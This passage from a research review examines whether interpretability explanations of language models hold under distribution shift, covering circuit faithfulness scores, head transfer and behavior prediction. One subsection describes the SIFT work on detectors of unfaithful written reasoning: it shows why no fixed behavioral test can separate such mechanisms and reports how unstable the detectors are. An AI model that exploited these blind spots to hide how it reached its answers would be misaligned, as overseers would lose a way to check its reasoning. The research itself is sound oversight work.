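The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one family, and near 1 every subtask formed its own family. But the five groups also appeared in a map of the rankings that used no threshold.

Accuracy on 1,000 problems per subtask followed a similar pattern. Gemma did better when the first number was longer, and swapping the two lengths sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that the model doesn't use the fact that a + b equals b + a. The difference in accuracy alone is good evidence for this, because a model that always put the longer number first would do equally well either way. The rankings are more useful as a guide to further tests. If someone claims that Gemma adds the same way at every length, problems from different families are the natural place to look for a counterexample.

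A second experiment shows why stability isn't always desirable. Sun gave phi-1.5, another small model, logical expressions to evaluate. If an expression contains only "not", adding brackets can't change the answer, so a competent model could treat both versions alike. Phi-1.5 ranked its connections differently for the two, and its accuracy fell by 40 percent when Sun added brackets. When expressions also include "and", brackets can change the answer, so Sun expected the rankings to differ, and they did.

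Stability in this sense is a property of the model, whereas a shift test is supposed to evaluate an explanation. If phi-1.5 really does process brackets differently, a faithful explanation has to describe a separate procedure for each case. Sun also accepts that two different rankings can correspond to the same algorithm, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the model has switched algorithms.

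In Sun's last experiment, the rankings were more stable when two larger models wrote out their reasoning before judging statements about sports. But Sun split those statements at random, so the experiment measured how much the rankings vary between samples of the same task. This is closer to Wu and colleagues' question than to a test under distribution shift.

### Moving one head's activity into another prompt

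Explanations often assign a function to each part they list, such as "this head carries the instruction to add". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such claims in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. If a head's activity carries an instruction to add, copying that activity from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should push the model toward addition.

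The most instructive case is clock arithmetic in Qwen, where Quirke first gathered three kinds of evidence that researchers commonly use to assign a role:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other kind of prompt.
- **Decodability.** A simple classifier could read information about the task from the heads' activity.
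- **Reversibility.** After zeroing the most important head, Quirke restored its normal activity on the words of the prompt. This repaired 82 percent of the damage. Restoring it on the words of the answer repaired 6 percent.

Quirke then copied that head's activity from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, the rise was 1.338, or about 3.8 times, so the head had carried over something about the source prompt but nothing specific to addition.

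Quirke ran the full transfer test, with controls, on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed. Of the eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the restoration test on the words of the prompt, five had negative or near-zero effects, and three moved the scores no more selectively than the controls. All eight were necessary, decodable and reversible, so these three properties support the claim that the model needs the head on those prompts, but not the stronger claim that the head holds a reusable instruction.

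Such an instruction may still exist despite these failures. When Quirke copies one head's activity into a subtraction prompt, the rest of the network is still processing a request to subtract and may outweigh the copied activity. Quirke's checks support this explanation. Adding a known task signal raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent on prompts that left the task unspecified, but had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. The head experiments used prompts of the second kind.

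As a further check, Quirke trained a tiny network to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact signal for the operation. Changing that signal switched the operation in 94 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for the strongest random change. So the method can override an explicit request when the signal is strong enough. However, this signal combined the output of many components, and Quirke has not matched this result with a single head in a large model.

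Quirke also tested a broader signal in Qwen on problems such as (a + b) × c, using the difference between the network's typical activity for a + b and for a − b. The switched answer appeared in none of the 32 trials in each direction, so the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 percent. This rules out a large effect for this signal at the layer where Quirke added it, though one of the two directions barely disturbed the output, making it a weaker test.

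### Replacing the rest of the network is also a shift

Quirke deliberately put one signal into an unfamiliar setting. The ordinary circuit faithfulness score does something similar to every part of a circuit. Those parts were trained alongside the rest of the network, but during scoring they receive zeros, averages or activity from another prompt in place of the network's usual activity. Geng, Zhang and colleagues call this change context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026).

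Suppose a component inside the circuit responds only when its total input exceeds 3. Another part of the circuit supplies 2, and a component outside the circuit supplies another 2 on every prompt. Since the outside component's output never varies, a researcher might reasonably leave it out of an explanation of how the model distinguishes prompts. The circuit still works if the test replaces that output with its average, because the total stays at 4, but replacing it with zero lowers the total to 2 and the circuit fails. A cruder circuit that doesn't depend on the outside component could then score higher, even though it describes the model less well.

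To see how often this happens, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often it gave the same answers as the model on 100 new prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score matches the model's answers less often on the new prompts. They tested four tasks in ordinary language models and ten in small networks whose mechanism is known because researchers built it in.

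First they altered known circuits by swapping some of their connections for others. One of the tasks was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 has to complete a phrase such as "The siege lasted from 1641 to 16" with a later year. When the replacement activity came from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4 percent of pairs of altered circuits. When the replacement was zeros, it misranked 53.4 percent, about as often as chance would. The circuits and the check on new prompts were the same in both cases. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit that the score favored did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

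Next they compared circuits that four search methods had found on the four ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the score misranked these circuits and how many percentage points worse the higher-ranked circuit was in those cases.

| Search method | Misranked, activity from other prompts | Average loss | Misranked, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2 percent | 2.0 | 42.9 percent | 11.8 |
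| EAP | 15.9 percent | 1.8 | 44.1 percent | 4.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 percent | 0.9 | 39.9 percent | 1.4 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 percent | 1.1 | 37.6 percent | 1.4 |

The rates of 13.2 to 24.4 percent are less serious than they sound. With 100 test prompts, a one-point loss is a single prompt, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for these comparisons. A different set of prompts might well reverse many of the closest pairs. The losses on Greater-Than under zeros are far too large to come from the choice of prompts.

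Geng and colleagues' yardstick is a circuit's behavior on held-out prompts, but to measure that behavior they also have to replace the activity in the rest of the network, always with activity from other prompts. In the second column of the table, the score and the yardstick therefore distort the circuit's context in the same way. But they use separate prompts, and the score compares whole probability distributions while the yardstick looks only at final answers (or, on Greater-Than, at whether the year is late enough). A circuit can match the probabilities closely and still get a few close calls wrong. These rates show that two reasonable measures of behavior often disagree, and they would even if distorting the context had no effect.

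The networks with known mechanisms offer a firmer reference point. In one, the known circuit matched the full network's answers 99.9 percent of the time. With activity from other prompts as the replacement, the score misranked 1.1 percent of the comparisons between this circuit and altered versions of it. With zeros, it misranked 71.7 percent, and the circuit it favored was worse by 61 points on average. This is strong evidence against relying on zeros, but it gives much less reason to distrust activity from real prompts, at least for that network.

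Geng and colleagues then tested their explanation. They took 100 misranked pairs in which the error had persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the normal signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then ranked higher, both on the prompts used to choose the signals and on new ones. The circuits hadn't changed, so their ranking must have depended on the signals outside them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside signals was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component.

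The 96 cases are less decisive than they may seem, because Geng and colleagues chose pairs with persistent errors and allowed up to 50 attempts on each. A search that flexible might also reverse plenty of correct rankings. Running it on correctly ranked pairs would show how much of the success is specific to errors. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also give a circuit information it couldn't have computed itself. They add that even their better circuits may match the model's answers without containing its mechanism.

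Context distortion complicates some of the transfer results too. When Rai and colleagues moved Llama's name-completion circuit from sentences about two people to sentences about three, the corrupted sentences also changed from two people to three, so the circuit's parts received different replacement signals as well as different inputs. The score of 0.57 could mean that Llama handles three people differently, that some component does a different job there, or that the circuit needs a background signal that the new replacements no longer supply. Repeating the test with average activity as the replacement, and with activity from several other sets of prompts, would help separate these possibilities. If the score stayed near 0.57 each time while the local circuit stayed near 0.98, the replacement signals probably wouldn't explain the low score. Qwen's failure on the eighth item is less open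 to this doubt, because the corrupted prompts for every position kept the same kind of list and asked about a box that wasn't in it.

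## Predicting new behavior with and without the true mechanism

Most of the tests so far compare an explanation with the model after the data have changed. Researchers can also use a model's internals on familiar inputs to predict its behavior on new ones. Two such studies seem to disagree about whether good predictions require the true mechanism. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that the best predictors were features the model uses to produce its answers. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found attention patterns that predicted which rule a model would follow, although some of those patterns worked against the rule.

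### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer a prompt correctly. In one of their tasks, the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, as in "Ann and Paul were working at the station. Paul decided to give a ticket to". They used an explanation from earlier research, according to which the model determines whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.

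They first had to find where the network stores the position. Using prompts that the model answered correctly, they adjusted a set of directions in the network's activations until copying the activity along them from one prompt to another changed the answer as the explanation predicts. This is an interchange intervention on part of a layer's activity. They then scored new prompts by a method they call counterfactual simulation:

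1. Run the new prompt and record the activity along the position directions. For the sentence about Ann and Paul, it should encode "first".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one in which Tom and Sue are working and Tom gives something away. The normal answer is "Sue", the second name.
3. Copy the recorded activity into the run on the familiar prompt. The answer should change from "Sue" to "Tom".
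4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the predicted answer.

If 18 of 20 runs give the predicted answer, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the position properly.

The other method, value probing, takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. It trains a simple classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the activity along the same directions. The score for a new prompt is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. A prompt will still score high when the model has clearly computed the wrong position, which may be one reason value probing usually did worse.

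Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, each with two kinds of new data. They chose changes that left the task the same but made the model less accurate.

| Task | Changes that produced the new data |
|---|---|
| Giving the name that appears once | Chinese names; a reworded prompt |
| Judging whether a price is between two limits | A different currency; typing errors |
| Naming the country a city is in | A prompt in another language; different example cities |
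| Answering multiple-choice exam questions | Options labeled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra, misleading option |
| Following an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded prompt |

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 settings, and its average AUC was 13.84 percent higher than earlier methods'. With Chinese names, the model's accuracy on name completion fell from 98 to 83 percent. In that setting, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.997, while the model's confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gives to its own output, had an AUC of 0.767.

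Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew as the shift hurt the model's accuracy more. In the country task, the prompt begins with example cities. When all the examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and both counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score had an AUC of about 0.93. When all the examples were in Suriname, accuracy was 72 percent, and the best confidence score's AUC fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

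The comparison may not be entirely fair. In name completion, Huang and colleagues let the expected position in step 3 be taken from either the new prompt's text or the model's answer to it. Someone who takes it from the text is already using the right answer, information that a confidence score cannot include.

A fairer test of causal features uses the same method on different parts of the network. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate right answers from wrong ones, using either features with a known causal role or background features without one. The average AUC across the ten settings was 0.78 with causal features and 0.68 with background features. Causal features did better in seven settings but worse on reworded name prompts, where their AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.75 for background features.

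Counterfactual simulation has a smaller advantage where researchers understand only part of the mechanism. For exam questions, the explanation covers how the model selects an option but not how it works out the law or algebra. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. With the misleading option added, counterfactual simulation was only slightly ahead, with an AUC of 0.810 compared with 0.770 for confidence.

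A feature with a causal role isn't necessarily a good predictor either. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right. For example, a model might always register the names in a sentence correctly and then choose the wrong one. Changing that record would change the answer, but the record would be accurate whether the answer was right or wrong, so it wouldn't help predict correctness.

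### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a whole model would follow. They trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. For a string of n symbols, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of "(" and ")" among the first j symbols.

- **Counting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- **Nesting rule:** the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

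Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one and make no mistakes. The new strings satisfied only the counting rule. For example, "())(" has two of each symbol, but its first three symbols include one "(" and two ")".

The 270 models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 new strings and scored it by how often it answered "false", the correct answer under the nesting rule. Sixty-six models scored 0, so they followed the counting rule exactly. Twenty-eight scored at least 90 percent, including three that scored 100. The other 176 fell in between, so saying that a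 model "follows the nesting rule" is often an approximation.

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. They call a position a violation if the string up to that point contains more ")" than "(". They call a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string separates violations from other positions on at least 80 percent of strings that contain both. They found two main kinds:

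- **Violation-detecting heads** give more attention to violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** give more attention to violations if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise to the other positions.

In "())(", only the third symbol is a violation. A violation-detecting head would attend mainly to that symbol, while a sign-matching head would attend mainly to the other three. Among models that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads.

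Having a hierarchical head was a good predictor that a model would follow the nesting rule. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head answered "false" on more than half of the new strings. Of the models that answered this way, 68 percent had a hierarchical head, so some apparently followed the nesting rule by other means.

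Training settings were also informative, because depth and weight decay strongly influence which rule a model learns. Li and colleagues therefore compared several predictors on held-out models. In one test they held out random models, and in the other, every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

| Predictor | AUC, random models left out | AUC, whole settings left out |
|---|---|---|
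| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the best predictor for settings the researchers had seen, but they were barely better than chance for an unseen one. The heads remained useful there but became less reliable. The general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, did about as well as the heads even though they don't refer to nesting. The interpretation in terms of violations made the prediction easier to understand but no more accurate.

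### Removing a sign can strengthen the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads implement the nesting rule by making every head in a model spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on the new strings in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the rule. It raised accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, so those heads had been interfering with the rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects but gave the same pattern.

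The reversal depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the new strings. Li and colleagues sorted them this way because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on the new ones. When they instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy on new strings for both kinds, so the heads used to make the original prediction don't show the reversal. But hierarchical heads identified on the new strings were also associated with the nesting rule, so the result still shows that a head can be a sign of a rule while making the model less likely to follow it.

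The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6 percent. The correlation between a model's change on familiar strings and its change on new ones was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that models contain backup circuits that compensate for an ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. The correlation may also be low partly because the effects on familiar strings varied so little. In either case, a component whose ablation has little effect on familiar data may still matter a great deal on new data.

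### Heuristics that are dormant on familiar data

On the new strings, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay followed neither rule and instead answered "true" if the string began with "(" and "false" if it began with ")". On familiar strings, this heuristic would get all the true ones right but only half of the false ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent. These models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, so they must have used something else there.

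Li and colleagues think the heuristic comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress, but only on familiar data. Many one-layer models that ended up with the counting rule had periods during training when they scored about 55 percent on the new strings, as the heuristic does. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up with the counting rule, perhaps because weight decay removes circuits that no longer help. This evidence is behavioral. Finding the leftover circuit and ablating it would be a more direct test.

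A dormant heuristic is hard to find in advance because it has no detectable effect on the model's outputs for familiar strings. An explanation of one of these models could be faithful on every familiar string and still fail on new ones, as in the earlier example of a model that switches inputs when x3 is negative.

### The same prediction in English sentences

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. The models could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same result on the training sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule begins the question with "Doesn't".

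This time the researchers looked for heads in the first three layers that gave more than 20 percent of their attention to the main clause's auxiliary on at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of those, 76 percent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85 percent of all the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 67 percent of the 79 models followed the rule. Finding the head raises the estimated chance that a model follows it only modestly, from 67 to 76 percent.

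Li and colleagues call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but attention on the familiar sentences isn't enough to justify the name. The main clause's auxiliary always comes first in those sentences, so a head that simply attends to the first auxiliary would also fit the label. The label could therefore be a spurious summary of what the head does. Measuring its attention on sentences where the first auxiliary belongs to another clause would show whether it is.

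Ablating the heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point and had no effect on familiar ones. The experiment therefore replicated the prediction but not the reversal, so Li and colleagues present the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general pattern.

### A cause and a reliable sign

The results are compatible because the studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers will be right, so the useful features are those that differ between its right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues predict which of many models have learned a certain rule. A feature can help with that if it tends to develop along with the rule, regardless of how it affects any particular answer.

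The number of fire engines at a fire predicts the damage because larger fires attract more engines and cause more damage, even though the engines reduce it. Sign-matching heads may be similar. Suppose that 50 of 100 models learn the nesting rule and would score 90 percent on new strings, but 40 of them also develop a head that lowers their score to 80. The other 50 models score 10 percent and have no such head. Models with the head average 80 percent and models without it average about 23, so the head is an excellent sign that a model has learned the rule, even though removing it would raise the model's score from 80 to 90.

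Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning the rule or mechanisms that malfunction on new data. An earlier version of their work, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), used the same task to argue that interventions are not the only basis for explaining behavior. The early-layer features in the other study are a converse case, since they affect the answer but are not a good sign of whether it is right.

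The two studies also intervene differently. The parentheses study removes a pattern by spreading a head's attention evenly, while counterfactual simulation involves copying a specific value and checking whether the answer changes in a specific way. To run a comparable experiment on the parentheses models, researchers would look for activity that encodes whether a violation has occurred and copy it between strings. If the answers changed as the nesting rule predicts, that activity would be a better candidate for the mechanism than the attention patterns.

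A reliable sign can also make an unfaithful explanation predict behavior correctly under shift. Suppose someone says that a model follows the nesting rule because a sign-matching head applies it. Their prediction that the model will reject most of the new strings may well be correct, even if the head makes the model worse at rejecting them.

### Predicting generalization from circuits

Other researchers use circuits to predict how accurate a model will be on new data. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose two measures for image models, neither of which needs correct labels for the new images. To choose among models before deployment, Dependency Depth Bias compares how much a model relies on its deeper and shallower layers. The Circuit Shift Score measures how much a model's circuit changes between familiar and new images, and is used to monitor the model after deployment.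 Peng and colleagues report that the measures correlated with performance better than existing alternatives by averages of 13.4 and 34.1 percent.

In some comparisons, Dependency Depth Bias predicts accuracy on new images only slightly better than accuracy on familiar images does. Across 12 shifts among photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, the best version of the measure has an average rank correlation of about 0.90 with accuracy on the new images, compared with 0.88 for accuracy on familiar images, according to figures in the supplement to *Inside-Out*.

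Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare the circuits that a model uses for each class of image, such as dogs or horses. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

average similarity of same-class circuits across domains − average similarity of different-class circuits across domains.

The score is high when a model's circuits for dogs in photographs resemble its circuits for dogs in sketches, and its dog circuits differ from its horse circuits. Across 48 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy under distribution shift was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the best of three methods that compare activations.

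Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with enough sampled domains, the estimated scores will rank models in the order of their true average scores. To conclude that this is also the order of their accuracy, they assume that a more accurate model always has a higher true score. They check this assumption only empirically, and the rank correlation is 0.88, so some pairs of models are in the wrong order. Unless sampling error accounts for all of those pairs, the assumption is false for these 48 models and the guarantee doesn't apply to them, though the score may still be a useful guide to their accuracy.

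These measures use causal evidence about which connections matter, but they indicate how well a model generalizes and don't explain its individual answers. A change in the circuit may be a sign of lower accuracy without showing which images the model will get wrong or why. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* deliberately takes this approach, comparing such measurements to medical biomarkers, which can indicate a patient's prognosis without a full account of the disease.

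A circuit can also help predict individual errors. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses further training to concentrate a behavior in fewer connections, then checks whether the resulting circuit's preference between answers predicts the original model's mistakes. The circuit from the retrained model had a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the original model. The original model's own preference would predict the errors perfectly, because it determines them, so the result shows how much information a small circuit retains.

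### A failure case derived from a mechanism

Knowing a mechanism can also suggest which new inputs to try. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. According to the paper's explanation, the model counts the characters since the last line break, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. The researchers supported this by replacing the activity that encodes the count with the typical activity for other counts, which changed where the model broke the line.

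Some of the attention heads involved normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes attend to "@@" instead. Records of code changes use "@@" as a separator, and counting from it can make sense there. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it isn't a separator.

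Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into a prose passage without changing the length of the line. The attention heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the new symbols, and the model stopped predicting a line break where one belonged. The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The few that were much more disruptive were mostly sequences that appear in code or act as separators. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

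This is good evidence for the explanation because it led testers to a specific failure they would be unlikely to look for otherwise. The comparison with other pairs also makes it unlikely that any meaningless insertion would have the same effect. But all 180 sequences went into one passage, and the relation between attention and disruption is a correlation. A stronger test would leave "@@" in the passage and restore the heads' normal attention. If the line break came back, that would show that the distraction caused the failure.

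The mechanism's details may not carry over to other models or tasks. In Gurnee and colleagues' account, the network represents character counts along a curve in its activations. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three other models. They found such curves in tasks where the model can read the quantity from individual tokens, but not in tasks that require it to combine information from different positions. This result limits only broader claims about how language models count.

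### Instrumentalists and realists

Li and colleagues defend their approach as instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, whereas realists hold that scientific theories should also describe what is really there. On the instrumentalist view, hierarchical attention can be part of a good theory of a model if it lets us predict how the model will treat new inputs, even if ablation shows that the model doesn't implement the rule.

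Li and colleagues point out that other sciences often rely on correlations. Geneticists can link red hair to painkiller response without editing any genes. Interventions can also mislead, since gene editing can trigger a cell's defenses against cancer and distort the results of cancer research. Li and colleagues think that interventions on neural networks may have similar side effects. Their own results also support their case. If a quarter of sign-matching heads behave differently on new strings, a description of such a head may be wrong for those strings even if the model still follows the nesting rule.

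A realist can accept the predictions but object that they don't explain why the sign works or when it will stop working. The AUC for the heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when Li and colleagues moved to unfamiliar training settings, and a larger change in training might eliminate the link. Knowing why the heads develop along with the rule would help researchers predict where that would happen. The realist can also cite "@@", which Gurnee and colleagues found because they knew what particular heads do.

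The disagreement matters most when someone wants to change a model. If a developer strengthened the sign-matching heads to make a model follow the nesting rule more closely, the model would probably follow it less closely. The developer could still safely use the heads to choose among models if the models came from similar training runs and the heads had worked as an indicator for such models before.

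Instrumentalism is therefore most useful to someone who has many similar models and a way to check the predictions. Li and colleagues had 270 small models and knew in advance which rules to test. A company with a single large model can't learn from that model alone which attention patterns usually accompany a rule. But it can intervene on the model repeatedly and compare thousands of its right and wrong answers, as Huang and colleagues did with Llama.

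## Mechanisms that no change of inputs can tell apart

The counting and nesting rules give different answers to strings such as "())(", so Li and colleagues could find out which rule a model followed by testing it on new strings. But two models can carry out the nesting rule in different ways and still give the same answer to every string. When they do, no change of inputs will reveal which method a model uses.

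### Why new inputs are not enough

Suppose networks M and N give the same output for every possible input but compute it by different steps. A tester who can't see inside them chooses an input, records the output and repeats, perhaps using earlier outputs to choose later inputs.

1. The tester knows nothing at the start, so the first input is the same for both networks.
2. Both networks return the same output, so the tester has the same record for each and chooses the same second input.
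3. This continues for as long as the test does, so the two records are identical, and so is the verdict on any explanation.

If an explanation is right about M and wrong about N, a test that accepts it for M must accept it for N too. A distribution shift changes only which inputs the tester draws, so it can't distinguish M from N. A larger sample can't either, although it can help when a disagreement exists and the tester has missed it by chance.

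Two programs that check whether parentheses are balanced provide an example. The running-count program starts at 0, adds 1 for each "(" and subtracts 1 for each ")". It answers "false" if the count ever falls below 0 or ends above 0, and "true" otherwise. The deletion program repeatedly removes the leftmost adjacent "()" and answers "true" if nothing is left at the end.

| String | Running count | Deletion | Answer from both |
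|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | (()()) → (()) → → nothing | True |
|)( | 1, 0, −1 |)( → )( | False |

They agree on every other string as well. The count rises by 1 and falls back across an adjacent "()", so deleting the pair leaves all other counts unchanged and can't remove a negative count. The running-count program therefore gives the same answer before and after each deletion. When the deletions stop, no "(" comes directly before a ")", so every remaining ")" comes before every remaining "(". The running-count program accepts such a string only if it is empty, because a ")" at the start takes the count to −1 and a string of only "(" ends above 0.

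The explanation "the program keeps a running count" therefore has a fidelity of 1 for the deletion program on every distribution, however long or deeply nested the strings, even though it is false.

Real networks may be easier to tell apart because they make mistakes. Suppose one network can count no higher than 10 and another can delete no more than 10 pairs. Given eleven copies of "()" in a row, the counting network answers correctly, since its count never exceeds 1, but the deleting network has one pair left over and outputs "false". The two networks therefore compute different functions, and a shift to longer strings exposes the difference.

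### The same limit for any fixed set of tests

Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, prove a more general version of this limit. They study detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer. A behavioral detector applies a fixed set I of interventions, such as rewording the question or deleting a step of the reasoning, and sees only the model's responses. If R(M) is the record of those responses for mechanism M, the detector's score is

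D(M) = g( R(M) ),

where g turns a record into a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the written reasoning produces the answer in one mechanism and merely accompanies it in another. If both mechanisms respond identically to every intervention in I, they get the same score, because g receives the same record. A more powerful detector can't help, and neither can more data from the same interventions.

Suppose a model works out a sum in writing, states the total and repeats it in a closing sentence. A tester who only deletes the closing sentence will see no change in the answer, whether the model reads the total from its reasoning or ignores the reasoning. Changing the total everywhere it appears would distinguish the two cases.

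The theorem assumes that the responses match exactly. It doesn't show that real models contain such pairs of mechanisms, or how common they are. But the proof doesn't require the interventions to be on inputs, so a tester who adds internal interventions still can't tell apart mechanisms that respond identically to every intervention in the larger set. Joshi and colleagues compare such mechanisms to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. A tester can distinguish the filings with a magnet, but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

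Mohammad and colleagues add that a detector can separate two mechanisms if it uses an internal measurement that differs between them. But networks can differ internally in ways unrelated to faithfulness, so the tester still needs a reason to think that this measurement indicates which mechanism is faithful.

Their other main result about detector errors concerns surface features such as length. Let m be the detector's score minus its threshold for calling the reasoning faithful, Δ a small change in the feature, and γ the sensitivity of the score to it. Then

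share of verdicts that change ≥ ½ · Pr[ |m| ≤ γ|Δ| ].

This assumes that the score moves roughly in proportion to Δ, that increases and decreases are equally likely, and that Δ is independent of m. If 30 percent of scores are close enough to the threshold for the change to push them across, half of those will move toward it, so about 15 percent of verdicts will change. A detector can rank every faithful case above every unfaithful one and still be this unstable if many of its scores lie near the threshold.

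Length mattered little in their experiments, which used 14,996 samples of written reasoning based on 750 problems. They reworded, translated and otherwise changed the samples in ways meant to preserve faithfulness. For a detector based on attention patterns, sensitivity to length implied that at least 1.9 percent of verdicts would change, but 28.2 percent did. Changes in verdict had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in length, compared with 0.19 with overlap in vocabulary and 0.23 with shifts in meaning.

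Retraining the attention-based detector from a different random start changed 23.2 percent of its verdicts without any change to the text. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that such randomness causes over 80 percent of the instability across all detectors, but their figures support this only for the attention-based detector. For the other five, the share is 27 to 30 percent. They also report testing eight models and six detectors in one place and two of each in another, so the measurements deserve much less confidence than the theorem.

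Their own detector, SIFT, uses the model's activations. It changed only about 10 percent of its verdicts, but it gave no verdict in 51 percent of cases. When SIFT and an ensemble of simpler detectors each gave verdicts in 70 percent of cases, their overall scores were 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. The theorem gives a reason to look inside the model, but these experiments are weak evidence that doing so helped.

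### Changing the count

An interchange intervention can separate the two parentheses programs. Suppose the base is "()))" and the source is "((()". After two symbols, the running count is 0 in the base and 2 in the source. If a tester copies the 2 into the base run, the program reads the remaining "))", its count falls to 1 and then 0, and it answers "true". Both strings are unbalanced and normally get the answer "false", so copying the source's final answer couldn't have produced this result.

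The deletion program stores only the remaining string, so it has no number to replace. A tester could make it answer "true" by replacing the first two brackets of the base with "((", but that amounts to changing the input to "(())", for which any correct program would answer "true". The intervention separates the programs only if the tester requires the count to be stored separately from the brackets.

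Nobody knows in advance where a count would be in a neural network, so researchers have to search the activations for it. The more flexible the search, the more likely they are to find a "count" in a network that doesn't use one.

### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether current tests single out one explanation even when researchers can try every possible explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two combinations that should give 1.

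The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could list every circuit. Of these, 85 gave all the right answers on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms had placements that passed the interchange interventions perfectly, 159 in total.

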